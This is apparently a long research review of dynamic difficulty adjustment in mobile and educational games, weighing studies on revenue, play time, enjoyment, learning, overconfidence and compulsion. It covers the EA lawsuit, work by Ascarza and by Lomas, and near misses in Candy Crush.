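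The increase in total payments is much clearer. The working paper estimates that the new system led to about 13 more purchases per 1,000 players over 30 days, including about five for gates and five for boosters. This could happen even if players became no more willing to pay at each gate, because people who keep playing reach more gates and hard levels.

The published paper gives the extra revenue as 7 cents per player in one place and 8 cents in another, with about four-fifths of it from purchases. These are rough estimates because the company did not share its advertising income and disguised its sales figures, so the researchers assumed $4.21 per purchase and an industry-average rate for ads. They give the advertising income as 1.40 cents a round, apparently by mistake, since their stated basis of $7 per thousand ads and one ad every five rounds comes to 0.14 cents. At 0.14 cents a round,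 13 more purchases and about 8,500 more rounds per 1,000 players add up to roughly $67, or 7 cents per player.

### Relief from frustration or a route to the next payment

The study recorded wins, stars, points, rounds, return visits and spending. Neither its main tables nor the working paper's appendix includes any measure of enjoyment. A summary by Columbia Business School, where Netzer works, nevertheless says that the approach increases players' enjoyment, and quotes him calling it "a win-win strategy". The researchers inferred from some players' lower activity that those players were enjoying the game less. Because this inference assumes that play reflects enjoyment, it can't show that the two are related.

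The results fit the idea that the company spared players frustration, since more players chose to return. Players classed as frustrated, meaning they had already failed their current level many times, responded more strongly than average in days and rounds played, but their overall spending rose no more than other players' did. If the system worked mainly by getting people to spend when they were most vulnerable, one would expect a larger rise in spending in this group.

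The results also fit a less generous explanation, that easier boards moved players along to the next point of payment. Players who had bought something before level 20, about 1% of the total, brought in more than twice as much extra revenue as the average player. The effect on purchases was also stronger for people who were further from a gate when the help began. They had more levels to enjoy before the next wait, but also more time to become invested in getting past it. The company had designed both obstacles, and it removed the difficulty that was driving people away while keeping the gates it could charge them to pass.

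Both accounts can be true of the same player. With only 13 more purchases per 1,000 people, most players probably got more free play and paid nothing extra. Whether they were better off depends on whether they enjoyed it and what they would otherwise have done. For the few who spent more, a dollar to avoid a five-day wait may have been good value or a purchase they regretted, and sales records don't show which.

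To separate the two accounts, the company could run a further experiment that opens the gates for free for half of each group and asks all players how much they enjoyed playing. If easier boards raised ratings even among players who didn't have to pay or wait, those players were getting something from the boards besides a way to reach the next gate. If rounds and payments rose but ratings did not, the win-win description would be hard to defend.

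The findings also apply only to less active players. Ascarza and colleagues expect that making the game too easy could put off people who want a challenge. They also ask whether easier boards stop players from developing skill, which could make the game harder for them when ordinary difficulty returns.

### Holding the share of winners at a preset level

The games company Playtika tuned difficulty to a different target, the share of players who complete an event. *DL-DDA* reports a test in an eight-day mini-game inside one of the company's larger games. The software set the number of points each player had to collect, and Playtika's product team wanted 8–10% of players to succeed.

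The software first divided players into 200 groups with similar habits. Within each group, a neural network used each person's previous two weeks of play to set a requirement that minimized this quantity:

variance of the requirements + average of (actual performance − requirement)²

The variance term keeps the requirements for similar players close together, which the researchers associate with fairness. The other term keeps each requirement near what the player is likely to achieve. The software then checked what share of the group would succeed, and raised the requirements if the share was too high or lowered them if it was too low. It repeated both steps until the results settled.

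These goals conflict. A requirement equal to each player's likely score would let very roughly half of them finish. To hold completion near 9%, the software has to set most players' requirements higher than they will reach. The completion target therefore largely determines the event's overall difficulty, which the neural network distributes among players.

About 200,000 people got requirements from the new system, and about 800,000 got them from rules that Playtika's staff had refined over several years. The completion rate was 8.7% with the new system and 12.0% with the old rules. Completion rates were more consistent with the new system, exceeding 16% in only five of the 200 groups, compared with 49 under the old rules.

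The researchers count this as an improvement because 8.7% is within the desired range. About 6,600 fewer of those 200,000 players finished than would have at the old rate. The paper reports no ratings, return visits or spending that would show whether the event became more fun, and it does not explain why 8–10% was the right range. A rarer prize may be more exciting, or the event may have disappointed more people. The test shows that Playtika could hit its target precisely, but not whether the target was a good one.

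### Difficulty tuned for advertising

Many mobile games offer rewarded ads, which players choose to watch in exchange for extra moves or another try. A harder level makes the offer more attractive, so the studio faces the same conflict as with boosters, except that players give up time instead of money. In *The Monetization Agent* (2026), Chang, Lei and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Tencent describe a system that sets difficulty to maximize the number of ads each player watches before leaving for good.

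The system assumes each player is one of several types, which differ in skill and tolerance for ads. It can't observe a player's type, so it keeps a probability for each and updates these after every attempt, based on whether the player won, watched an ad or left. If a player watches an ad after losing, for example, the system raises the probability that they are an ad-tolerant type. For each type, the researchers estimated how difficulty affects the chances of winning, watching an ad and quitting. They used these estimates to work out in advance which board to give at each point, and stored the results in a table small enough to use on a phone.

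The resulting policy makes the game easier at first, because over 80% of new players may leave within two days and the system needs time to gather data on those who stay. Once it has a fairly reliable estimate of a player's type, it makes the game harder for players receptive to ads and avoids sharp increases in difficulty for those likely to quit.

Chang and colleagues tested the system on new players in two commercial games. The table shows the change relative to each game's original difficulty:

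| Point in the game | Total ads, game A | Total ads, game B | Players remaining, game A | Players remaining, game B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −11.4% | −77.0% | +5.4% | +32.8% |
| Level 300 | +18.9% | +3.1% | +204.9% | +297.3% |
| Level 1,000 | +23.6% | +7.0% | not reported | not reported |

About three times as many players reached level 300 in game A, and about four times as many in game B. These figures probably overstate how much longer people stayed. Players who pass levels faster reach level 300 after fewer rounds, so easier boards would increase the number who get there even if everyone quit on the same day as before. Ascarza and colleagues avoided this problem by counting return visits by date. Chang and colleagues give only relative changes, so a threefold increase can still mean few people if hardly anyone reached level 300 before.

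Total ads rose much less than the number of players reaching level 300. Many players may have had an easier game with fewer ads along the way, which would benefit them. But the policy deliberately gives harder boards to the people most willing to watch ads, so that they need the offer more often. Chang and colleagues say the system reconciles making money with players' experience, and the evidence they report for the experience is retention.

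### The lawsuit against Electronic Arts

In November 2020, players accused EA in a class action of making sports games such as FIFA harder in order to sell ways around the difficulty, according to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*. The case concerned Ultimate Team, a mode in which people build a team of athletes and can buy "player packs". These packs are a kind of loot box, a purchasable virtual item with random contents.

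A class-action complaint against Electronic Arts alleged that the company secretly made in-game athletes perform worse than their listed abilities so that people would buy packs in the hope of finding better athletes. Advertising Law Updates' *Loot Boxes, Dynamic Difficulty Underpin Class-Action Complaint Against Electronic Arts* reports that the three named plaintiffs said this forced users to buy packs to progress.

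EA denied it in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, saying that it owns a patent on the technology but has never used it in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will. It gave the plaintiffs detailed technical information and let them speak with its engineers. They then voluntarily dropped the case on February 11, 2021, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA dropped*.

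The plaintiffs' decision to withdraw after seeing this information supports EA's account. But no court ruled on the facts, and the public description of what the engineers showed comes from EA. The case therefore provides no evidence that EA used difficulty to sell packs.

EA denies using the technology in those three series, or to help or hinder players in any online multiplayer mode. The denial does not cover single-player games such as EA's match-three game. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped*, EA says the technology is meant to prevent boredom and frustration. In the match-three game, however, the target was the number of rounds played.

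## Play time, enjoyment and learning at different difficulties

Electronic Arts and Ascarza et al. reported how much people played, but not whether they enjoyed the game more or got better at it. Some other studies found that people played longest when the game was easy, liked medium difficulty best or learned faster from harder tasks. But these results come from different games, and some trials found no effect on enjoyment.

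### The inverted-U hypothesis

If flow theory is right, enjoyment should rise with difficulty up to a point and then fall. Psychologists call this the inverted-U hypothesis because its graph looks like an upside-down U. Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, tested a version of it for games. They measured difficulty by the probability of success, and they measured how long people chose to play instead of how much they enjoyed playing.

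Researchers disagree about where the peak should be. Lomas and colleagues recount that one psychologist predicted a 50% chance of success, where the result is most uncertain, and another predicted 25–40%. Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi asked online chess players right after each game how much they had enjoyed it. Players most enjoyed facing opponents rated about 262 points above them, which gives them roughly a 20% chance of winning. They also preferred close games, whoever won.

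A newer explanation for the curve is that people enjoy making progress in learning. Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025), in *Leveling up fun*, point out that neither an adult nor a one-year-old learns anything from a lesson in tying shoelaces, which is too easy for the adult and too hard for the child. Someone who enjoys learning should therefore prefer a task between those extremes, and the best difficulty should change as the person improves.

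The hypothesis is hard to refute unless researchers agree on where enjoyment should peak. In *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023) ask what researchers should conclude if enjoyment peaked at a 95% chance of winning. They also criticize the many studies that ask players whether the difficulty felt balanced, since few people would say that a game they enjoyed was too hard. A better test sets the difficulty independently of what players say about it.

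### An easier number game kept people playing

Lomas and colleagues used Battleship Numberline, a maths game on a website popular with teachers of grades 4 to 8. In one version, the player sees a ship on a number line and types the number for its position. In the other, the player reads the position of a hidden submarine and clicks on the line. A close enough estimate blows up the target and earns a gold star. The game has no overall win or loss.

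A wider target makes the game easier because it allows a larger error. If a submarine is at 20 on a line from 0 to 100, a click at 29 misses a target that covers 10% of the line but hits one that covers 20%. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 10,478 sessions one of three target widths.

| Width of target (share of the line) | Success rate | Attempts per session | Seconds per session |
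|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 29% | 12.6 | 60.9 |
| 10% | 43% | 14.6 | 66.5 |
| 20% | 63% | 17.0 | 71.6 |

Players with the widest targets made 34% more attempts than those with the narrowest and played for 18% longer. Both groups' estimates were about equally accurate, so players with the widest targets succeeded more often only because the targets were bigger. The effect on playing time was about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with the variation between sessions.

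Submarine players made more attempts (17.0 against 12.2), but ship players spent more time (73 seconds against 60), because typing a number takes longer than clicking. A studio's choice between the two versions would therefore depend on whether it tuned the game to attempts or to time. When Lomas and colleagues multiplied these two measures of engagement and took the logarithm, the versions did not differ significantly.

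Even with the widest targets, players missed more than a third of the time, so the game might still have been too hard to show engagement falling as it got easier. The second experiment therefore included targets covering up to 40% of the line and time limits of up to 30 seconds. It also varied the numbers players had to place and the order in which they appeared. With 28,800 possible combinations and 69,642 sessions, there was an average of fewer than three sessions per combination, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict each combination's success rate. Engagement kept rising as predicted success increased, but there was little data on success rates above 90%, so engagement could still decline there.

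Engagement depended on more than success. When the game immediately repeated a number that a player had missed, the success rate rose but engagement hardly changed. Among stronger players working on fractions, a set of 45 different fractions produced more engagement than a set of six with the same success rate, and more than an easier set of 15. Variety can apparently make up for some added difficulty.

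### The easiest targets taught most slowly

Lomas and colleagues also measured learning in the second experiment by how quickly players' errors shrank with practice. They looked at the first 30 attempts of 1,392 players who had worked on decimals and made more than 30 attempts. Players with large targets improved more slowly than players with small ones (*p* = 0.02).

This may be partly because the game corrected players after a miss, so those with large targets received fewer corrections. Large targets also give players less reason to refine an estimate that already scores a hit.

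The learning result is weaker evidence than the play time result. It covers only people who played well beyond the average session, and target size may have affected who played that long. Weaker players improved faster than stronger ones, so a difference in who stayed could have produced the result. But the share of weaker players differed by only two percentage points between the groups, which the researchers judged too little to explain it. They measured errors during play rather than in a later test, so the result does not show how much players remembered.

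Players who spend longer on an easy game do not necessarily learn more in total. The researchers measured improvement against the logarithm of the number of attempts, because players learn less from each extra attempt than from the one before. On that scale, going from 12.6 attempts to 17.0, the gap in the first experiment, adds only about 12% to what a player learns. If players learned more than about 11% more slowly on the easy version, they would therefore learn less per session, despite the extra play. This is a rough deduction that combines the two experiments.

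This maths game is meant to teach, but tuning it for play time would have favoured the versions that taught most slowly. Learning matters less in a game meant only for fun. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026), a review of training games, notes that difficulty adjustment came from commercial games and aimed at engagement, flow and satisfaction rather than lasting competence.

Difficulty adjustment can still help people learn. *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game* (Robb and Zhang, 2022) describes an earlier trial of a game for learning Spanish. Students learned more when the game adjusted to their performance than when it simply became harder, although their motivation was about the same. A developer who measured only motivation would have had no reason to choose the version that taught more.

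### When players choose the difficulty

Lomas returned to the question with other researchers in *Is Difficulty Overrated?* (2017). In an experiment with 10,472 sessions of an online educational game, some players got a random difficulty and others chose their own. The easiest levels motivated players most when the game assigned the difficulty, but moderately difficult levels motivated them most when they chose it themselves.

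Choosing the difficulty may change how players feel about the result. Someone who has picked a strong opponent expects to lose sometimes and can take more pride in winning. Lomas and colleagues suggested in 2013 that players would value success more if they knew in advance how hard the task was. Their number game did not give players this information.

Another explanation is that different people choose different levels. Confident, keen players may pick harder levels, and they would play longer at any difficulty. Players were randomly assigned to have a choice or not, but those with a choice picked their own level. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving each player a level that someone else had chosen and telling them how hard it was.

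The same paper tested novelty and suspense, which often accompany difficulty. In 5,065 sessions, a moderate amount of novelty was more motivating than a little or a lot. In another 6,511 sessions, the suspense of a close game increased motivation. The paper concludes that designers should make educational games easy but interesting. If that is right, a hard level may keep people playing because it is new or close, and a studio could provide novelty and suspense without making players fail so often.

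Players of a match-three game with hidden adjustments don't choose their difficulty either. In Ascarza and colleagues' test, they played more when the boards were easier, which fits the result for assigned difficulty. Roohi and colleagues found that more people gave up on harder levels of Angry Birds, and they say this agrees with the 2013 finding that easier games produce more engagement.

### Votes on levels in three games

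Brändle and colleagues used players' votes instead of play time. They studied three games in which players design levels for one another, so the difficulty varies widely.

| Game | Levels | Votes | Measure of difficulty | Measure of liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robozzle (puzzle) | 7,994 | 376,341 | Players' ratings from 1 to 5 | Upvotes as a share of all votes |
| Trackmania (racing) | 138,662 | 614,770 | Creator's choice of four grades | Number of awards |
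| Super Mario Maker (running and jumping) | 115,032 | 795,313 | Share of players who never finished | Share of players who gave a star |

In all three games, liking peaked at an intermediate difficulty. The evidence from Robozzle is the least convincing because players rated the difficulty themselves and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have called a level moderate because they enjoyed it. In Trackmania, the number of awards depends partly on how many people drove a track, so tracks of medium difficulty could have the most awards because more people drove them.

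Super Mario Maker provides the best test, because difficulty is measured from what players did and the measure of liking accounts for how many people tried each level. The curve for this game had an extra bend, since players liked very easy levels more than slightly harder ones before liking rose towards the peak at medium difficulty. Brändle and colleagues suggest that people enjoy succeeding as well as learning, but they could not separate the two with these data.

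Creators of Super Mario Maker levels put each one in a difficulty category, which did not always match how often players failed. Players liked a level less when it was harder or easier than its category implied. The mismatch may not be what they disliked, since careless creators might both mislabel levels and build poor ones. If it is, hidden help could make a game less enjoyable while keeping people playing, because it makes the board easier without changing what the player expects.

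### What could reconcile the findings

Perhaps people persist longest at a different difficulty from the one they like best. Brändle and colleagues say that ratings measure "liking" and length of play measures "wanting", although they treat both as evidence of enjoyment. Their own experiments measured persistence, and those results look more like the number game's results than their vote data do.

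In one of these experiments, 98 people guessed numbers produced by a series of machines. Each machine's numbers varied around a fixed average, and the more they varied, the harder they were to guess. Participants received $3 for ten minutes, regardless of how many guesses they made, and could move to a new machine after three guesses. They stayed longest with the second-easiest of the five types of machine.

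In the other study, 44 people uncovered numbers on a grid. Some grids were smooth, so each number helped predict its neighbours, and others were close to random. People again persisted longest at the second-easiest of seven settings. Higher numbers also led them to uncover more tiles, although these grids required no more skill and the points did not add up to anything or earn them money.

These results suggest that a studio tuning for play time might make a game easier than players prefer. The evidence is indirect, since the votes and the measures of persistence come from different games and different people.

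The two studies also measure success at different levels. The 20% figure for chess is the chance of winning a whole game, while the 63% figure for Battleship Numberline is the chance of succeeding on a single shot. A chess player can make many good moves and still lose, and a match-three player makes many matches even in a failed round. Someone could want most moves to succeed and still enjoy uncertainty about the final result, so the two studies may not conflict.

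The players also differed. Most play in the number game happened during school hours, so many pupils were probably choosing between the game and other schoolwork. People who play online chess or Super Mario Maker have chosen the game, and often a particular opponent or level. Cutting and colleagues note that some gaming communities value difficulty as a test of skill, which casual players may not. Match-three players probably resemble the pupils in caring little for difficulty, but they are freer to stop.

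Another reason may be that sessions in the first number-game experiment averaged only about a minute, which is too short to show whether an easy game becomes boring after a month. Ascarza and colleagues followed players for longer and still found more play with easier boards, but only among people who had become less active.

### A direct comparison of enjoyment and playing on

Cutting and colleagues measured enjoyment and the decision to keep playing in the same people. They built a short board game in which the player and a computer opponent compete for coins, and programmed the opponent to aim for a 15-point loss, a draw or a 15-point win, depending on the version. The 311 paid participants played two full games, answered seven questions about enjoyment and then decided whether to play again without further pay.

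| Outcome | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Average enjoyment score | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Players who chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

The easy version had the highest enjoyment score but the lowest share of people who chose to play again. The differences between versions were not statistically significant on either measure.

With about 100 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, the averages must differ by about 0.28 standard deviations to reach significance. Enjoyment scores for the easy and hard versions differed by about 0.22 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect on playing time in the first number-game experiment. The results are therefore evidence against a large effect of difficulty on enjoyment, but not against an effect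 of about 0.22.

The opponent also adapted to each player, so people who improved still got roughly the same result in the next game. If people enjoy making progress, this adaptation removed what would have made a balanced game appealing. Brändle and colleagues interpret the experiment this way and take it as support for the idea that learning progress matters more than difficulty. However, participants played for only about seven minutes, which left them little time to feel that they were improving.

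People who enjoyed the game more were more likely to play again, whichever version they played. The relationship was statistically clear but weak, so whether someone played again was only weak evidence of how much they had enjoyed the game.

### Trials of difficulty adjustment

Trials that compare a game that adjusts its difficulty with an ordinary one have also produced mixed results. Robb and Zhang made a game in which players catch falling stars and dodge meteors. In one version, the meteors fell at a constant speed, and in another they sped up at every level. In the adjusting version, the game checked the player's success every five seconds and made the meteors slightly faster or slower. The analysis covered 221 people who played for 15 minutes.

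Players of the adjusting version had a median score of 5.05 out of 8 per level, compared with 4.61 at constant speed and 3.74 when the game kept getting harder. Neither enjoyment nor flow differed significantly between the versions. The median enjoyment rating was 6 for both the adjusting and constant versions and 5 for the one that kept getting harder, and flow was highest at constant speed.

The higher scores do not prove that adjustment made people more skilful, since the game slowed down whenever they did badly. Robb and Zhang also removed some people from the adjusting group because their meteor speeds suggested they had left the game running without playing. They had no such record for the other groups, so removing people from only one group may have made that group look better. They measured enjoyment only roughly, with a single question.

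In an earlier trial, people who called themselves casual gamers enjoyed a simple game more when it adjusted to their performance, while experienced gamers preferred it to get steadily harder. This result favours adjustment in casual games, but only 19 of the 90 participants were in the casual group. In another trial, players enjoyed a memory game more when they controlled its difficulty themselves, even though they performed better when the software controlled it.

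Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *Adaptation in Digital Games*, found that players felt more immersed when a game adjusted to their performance without their noticing. Forty-two people played a shooting game with a goal of 300 points in 90 seconds. For 22 of them, the on-screen timer secretly ran faster when they were doing well and slower when they were doing badly, so a session could last from 72 to 108 seconds. These players averaged 121.05 on an immersion questionnaire, compared with 113.50 for the others.

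Players who got less time were about as immersed as those who got more, so the benefit did not come simply from making the game easier. The two groups also did not differ in how challenging they found it. Players with the adjusting timer reported a greater sense of control, although they did not know the software was changing their time. However, immersion means absorption rather than enjoyment, and each person played only one short session.

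In *Colwell's Castle Defence* (2018), players reported more enjoyment when the game adjusted its difficulty to their skill. The adjustment made the game easier for weak players, whose average enjoyment rating rose from 5.8 to 8 out of 10. It made the game harder for strong players, whose rating rose from 5.9 to 8.3 even though they played for less time. A studio looking only at minutes played would have counted the change for strong players as a failure. However, players rated both versions, so they may have guessed which one the developer hoped they would prefer.

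Average ratings can also hide changes in the kind of experience people have. In the shooting-game experiment *Being enjoyably challenged is the key to an enjoyable gaming experience*, the two hardest rounds accounted for almost 80% of the cases of flow and anxiety, and the two easiest accounted for 76% of the cases of boredom and relaxation. Making a game harder could therefore give some players flow and others anxiety while the average rating barely changes. This could explain why some trials found no effect.

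### Overconfidence

Hidden adjustment can also affect what players believe about their own ability. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) distinguishes objective difficulty, the probability of failing, from subjective difficulty, which researchers measure by asking players. It notes that very few studies have examined how the two relate.

In *From Objective to Subjective Difficulty Evaluation in Video Games*, Constant, Levieux and colleagues (2017) measured the gap between actual and perceived difficulty by having players bet on whether they would succeed in three games, which tested logic, movement and perception. Players strongly underestimated how hard the most difficult challenges were. Their gender, gaming habits and attitude to risk made no detectable difference.

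Constant and Levieux then compared random difficulty with difficulty that adapted to the player in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence* (2019). They again used three games with bets, and found that adaptation could make players highly overconfident. They suggest that this extra confidence may be part of why difficulty adjustment improves the experience of playing. If so, the benefit depends partly on players overestimating their chances.

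A likely reason is that hidden help makes success a poor guide to skill. In Battleship Numberline, wider targets more than doubled the success rate while accuracy hardly changed. Players who did not know the targets were wider could easily mistake the extra hits for skill. In a match-three game, the mistake would become obvious once the help ended. Before then, an overconfident player might pay for another attempt at a level they were unlikely to pass, but bets inside an experimental game cannot show how often people do this with real money.

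## How fun and compulsion have been measured

The experiments on difficulty mostly measured enjoyment, absorption or time spent playing. None of these shows whether a player found it hard to stop. To find out, researchers have to measure the urge to continue separately from enjoyment, in the same players.

### Ratings from playtests and surveys

The simplest way to measure fun is to ask players. In a playtest, a studio has people try a game, often before release, and then rate it. The rating covers about an hour of play by someone who knows the studio is watching. It can reveal a confusing tutorial or a dull level, but not whether the game will still be fun on day 28 or whether the player will by then be opening it out of habit.

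In-game surveys can reach people in ordinary life weeks after they install a game, but only if they are still playing. A typical mobile game loses most of its players within a week, so a later survey misses nearly everyone who quit because they disliked it. The average rating would therefore rise if a studio drove away its unhappiest players.

The wording of rating questions also matters. In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, participants rated how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive simple games were. The first three ratings grouped together statistically, but "addictive" did not fit with them, and the researchers replaced it with "absorbing" in later experiments. Participants seem to have taken "addictive" to mean something at least partly different from absorption, although reviewers often use the word as praise.

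### Questionnaires of need satisfaction

In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006), Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski tried to measure why games are fun. They drew on self-determination theory, which holds that people thrive when they feel that they act by choice (autonomy), are effective (competence) and are connected to others (relatedness). In their questionnaire, the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction, players rate statements such as "I felt very capable and effective" from 1 to 7.

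In the first study, 89 students played Super Mario 64 for 20 minutes and answered the questionnaire. They then chose between playing more and trying another popular game they had only read about. Thirty-one stayed with Mario and 54 switched. The correlation between enjoyment and staying was 0.46, so enjoyment accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their choices. Students who felt more autonomy or more competence enjoyed the game more, and those who stayed had felt more of both. But once the researchers took competence into account, autonomy no longer predicted who would stay.

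Even within 20 minutes, the feelings that predicted fun differed somewhat from those that predicted continued play. But a student who switched to the other game may have enjoyed Mario and been curious about the alternative, so the choice is a poor measure of an urge to continue.

The enjoyment scale seems to detect differences in quality. In a second study, 50 students were scheduled to play two adventure games, one with an average review score of 97.8% and the other with 56.6%. They gave the better-reviewed game 4.56 for enjoyment and the other 3.60. They also felt less energetic after playing either game than before, so researchers can't treat an enjoyment score as a measure of well-being.

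The questionnaire is less useful for detecting compulsion. According to the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Player Experience of Needs Satisfaction (PENS)*, Ryan and colleagues assumed that successful games were highly intrinsically motivating, meaning that people play them for their own sake. A critic would want to test whether that is true of a heavily tuned game. One item, "I felt controlled and pressured to be a certain way", comes close to describing compulsion, but researchers average it with four others about interest and freedom. A player who felt skilled and free during the game could score well and still have stayed up two hours later than planned.

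### Passion, disorder, regret and failed attempts to stop

The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes two kinds of passion for an activity. People with a harmonious passion choose the activity freely and fit it in with the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel that they can't help doing it, even when it conflicts with other things they value. Scales based on this distinction separate enjoyment from compulsion better than a single rating can. But they were designed for activities that people care about deeply. Someone who plays a match-three game on the bus may have neither kind of passion for it and still play more than they would like.

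Gaming disorder scales are designed to identify people whose play does serious harm. The American Psychiatric Association's proposed diagnosis lists nine symptoms, including preoccupation with games, failed attempts to cut down and continued play despite problems, and requires at least five within a year. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) note in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* that the association's description of the disorder refers to eight to ten hours or more of play a day. Casual games take up far less of most players' time, so they could cause a lot of minor regret without producing many cases of the disorder.

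These scales can also overcount. Suppose 2% of players have a disorder, and a questionnaire correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 players, it will flag 18 correctly and 49 wrongly, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged will not have the disorder. These numbers are invented, but any fairly accurate test for something rare has the same problem. The symptoms also concern all of a person's gaming over a year, so a studio's two-week A/B test of one game can't change them much.

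Regret is easier to connect to a particular session, because a researcher can ask players an hour later, or the next morning, whether they wish they had stopped sooner. The answer may depend on whether they won, or on guilt about games in general. But it reflects a comparison between what players did and what they now think they should have done, which enjoyment ratings and logs don't capture.

Failed attempts to stop are perhaps the most direct evidence of compulsion, because they show a person acting against their own stated intention. Ordinary game logs don't record intentions, so a player who deletes a game and reinstalls it a week later may have relapsed or may have bought a new phone. If a game let players set a limit before starting, the studio could record how often they overrode it. This measure would still miss players who never set a limit, and some who overrode theirs would have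 changed their minds for good reasons.

*A Factor-Based Exploration of Player's Continuation Desire in Free-to-Play Mobile Games* treats the wish to keep playing as a separate aspect of a player's experience, alongside enjoyment, immersion and flow. A strong wish to continue is normal in a good game and becomes a problem only when it conflicts with something else the player wants.

### Wanting and liking

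The idea that people can want something more without enjoying it more has a basis in neuroscience. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review three decades of work on this difference in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. They call the pleasure of receiving a reward "liking" and the pull towards it "wanting". Cues such as the sight of a drug, or of the place where a person used to take it, can trigger "wanting". It differs from a considered desire, such as wanting to finish a degree.

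Experiments suggest that the brain chemical dopamine makes animals pursue rewards without making them enjoy the rewards more. Scientists once thought that it produced pleasure. To test this, Berridge and others destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats still licked their lips, which they do when they like a taste. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, also rate the taste of chocolate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, without any sign that they liked it more.

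*The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* explains that liking and wanting normally go together because pleasure teaches the brain which cues are worth pursuing. Robinson and Berridge argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive to drug cues, so that "wanting" grows while liking stays the same or falls. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more while their liking for it stayed high, which suggests that enjoying something does not rule out being compelled to do it.

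People can be unaware of their own "wanting." In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel or another for salt water. They said that both solutions were worthless and that they were pressing the buttons equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A questionnaire about urges would have missed this, but a count of button presses alone can't show whether a person is acting on a craving, a plan or simple pleasure.

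It is uncertain how far this applies to games. Robinson and Berridge say that some people may develop the same oversensitivity without drugs, but their examples are food, gambling and sex. They also report that rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that predicts it every time. A match-three player faces similar uncertainty on every attempt, which makes the theory plausible for these games but doesn't confirm it.

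To test whether wanting and liking can change separately in a game, a studio could randomly assign players to two versions and ask both groups about enjoyment and urges during play. If players of one version started more rounds and reported stronger urges, but didn't enjoy the rounds more, wanting would have risen without liking. That still wouldn't prove compulsion, since people reasonably finish things they have stopped enjoying. The case would be much stronger if those players also played past limits they had set for themselves, or more often wished afterwards that they had stopped. If enjoyment rose along with the number of rounds, there would be much less reason to suspect compulsion.

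### Near misses in Candy Crush

When players of Candy Crush Saga narrowly fail a level, the game displays a message such as "You only needed 2 more jellies". After a clear failure, the message is only that they are out of moves. *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* (Larche, Musielak and Dixon, 2016) compares these near misses with slot-machine near misses, which can make gamblers want to continue even though they have won nothing.

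The researchers recruited 60 students who had reached at least level 70 and based their results on 57, of whom 48 were women. Each played about eight games on levels 15 below their personal best, while sensors recorded heart rate and sweating. After each game, players rated their arousal (how stirred up they felt) and their frustration. They also rated two statements about the urge to continue. One was "All I want to do is keep playing", and the other described a desire to play so strong it was almost a physical feeling. The researchers counted a loss as a near miss if the player had been within three moves of winning.

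Near misses were more frustrating than ordinary losses, by about 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. The urge to play was stronger after them, by about 0.37 points on a scale from 2 to 14. Both differences, calculated from the paper's test statistics, are small, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

The abstract overstates the result when it describes the urge after near misses as the most substantial of any outcome. The urge after near misses did not differ significantly from the urge after wins. The reported difference from ordinary losses only just reaches the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.05), and the test statistic of 1.95 implies a value nearer 0.056, just above it.

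Players' hearts beat faster before a near miss than before an ordinary loss, but changes in sweating did not differ. Players waited about 1.9 seconds after either kind of loss before moving on. They waited 12 seconds after a win, though they spent some of that time watching the winning animation.

The experiment also can't show that the near miss itself caused the stronger urge, because outcomes depended on how each game went. A player who came close may have been concentrating harder from the start. Evidence from gambling helps here. *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* reports an experiment that gave half the participants a near miss in their third scratch-card game and the other half an ordinary loss. The urge to gamble rose sharply after the near miss and fell after the ordinary loss.

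*Reinforcing Small Wins and Frustrating Near-Misses* describes an earlier scratch-card experiment in which participants reported more frustration after near misses but no stronger urge to play. They answered only after finishing their cards, and the researchers suspected that the urge had faded by then or that participants misremembered it. If so, a survey at the end of the week could miss an urge that kept someone playing late one night.

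Larche and colleagues' results suggest that a frustrating outcome may strengthen the urge to continue. They did not ask players how much they had enjoyed each game, so they could not tell whether this was wanting without liking. They also switched off the 30-minute waits for new lives, so they could not test whether a near miss makes people more willing to pay.

### Harder levels and the urge to continue

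Larche and Dixon (2020) next varied the difficulty in *The relationship between the skill-challenge balance, game expertise, flow and the urge*. Each player tried two easy games from the first few levels, four regular games near their own level and two hard games 100 levels above it. The researchers excluded 12 of the 72 players for winning a hard game or losing an easy one. The remaining 60 won all their easy games and, on average, about one of the four regular games.

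| Average rating | Easy | Regular | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom (0–4) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 1.73 | 3.65 | 4.27 |
| Arousal (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.85 | 2.98 |
| Flow | 2.62 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Urge to continue (2–14) | 6.84 | 7.58 | 7.70 |

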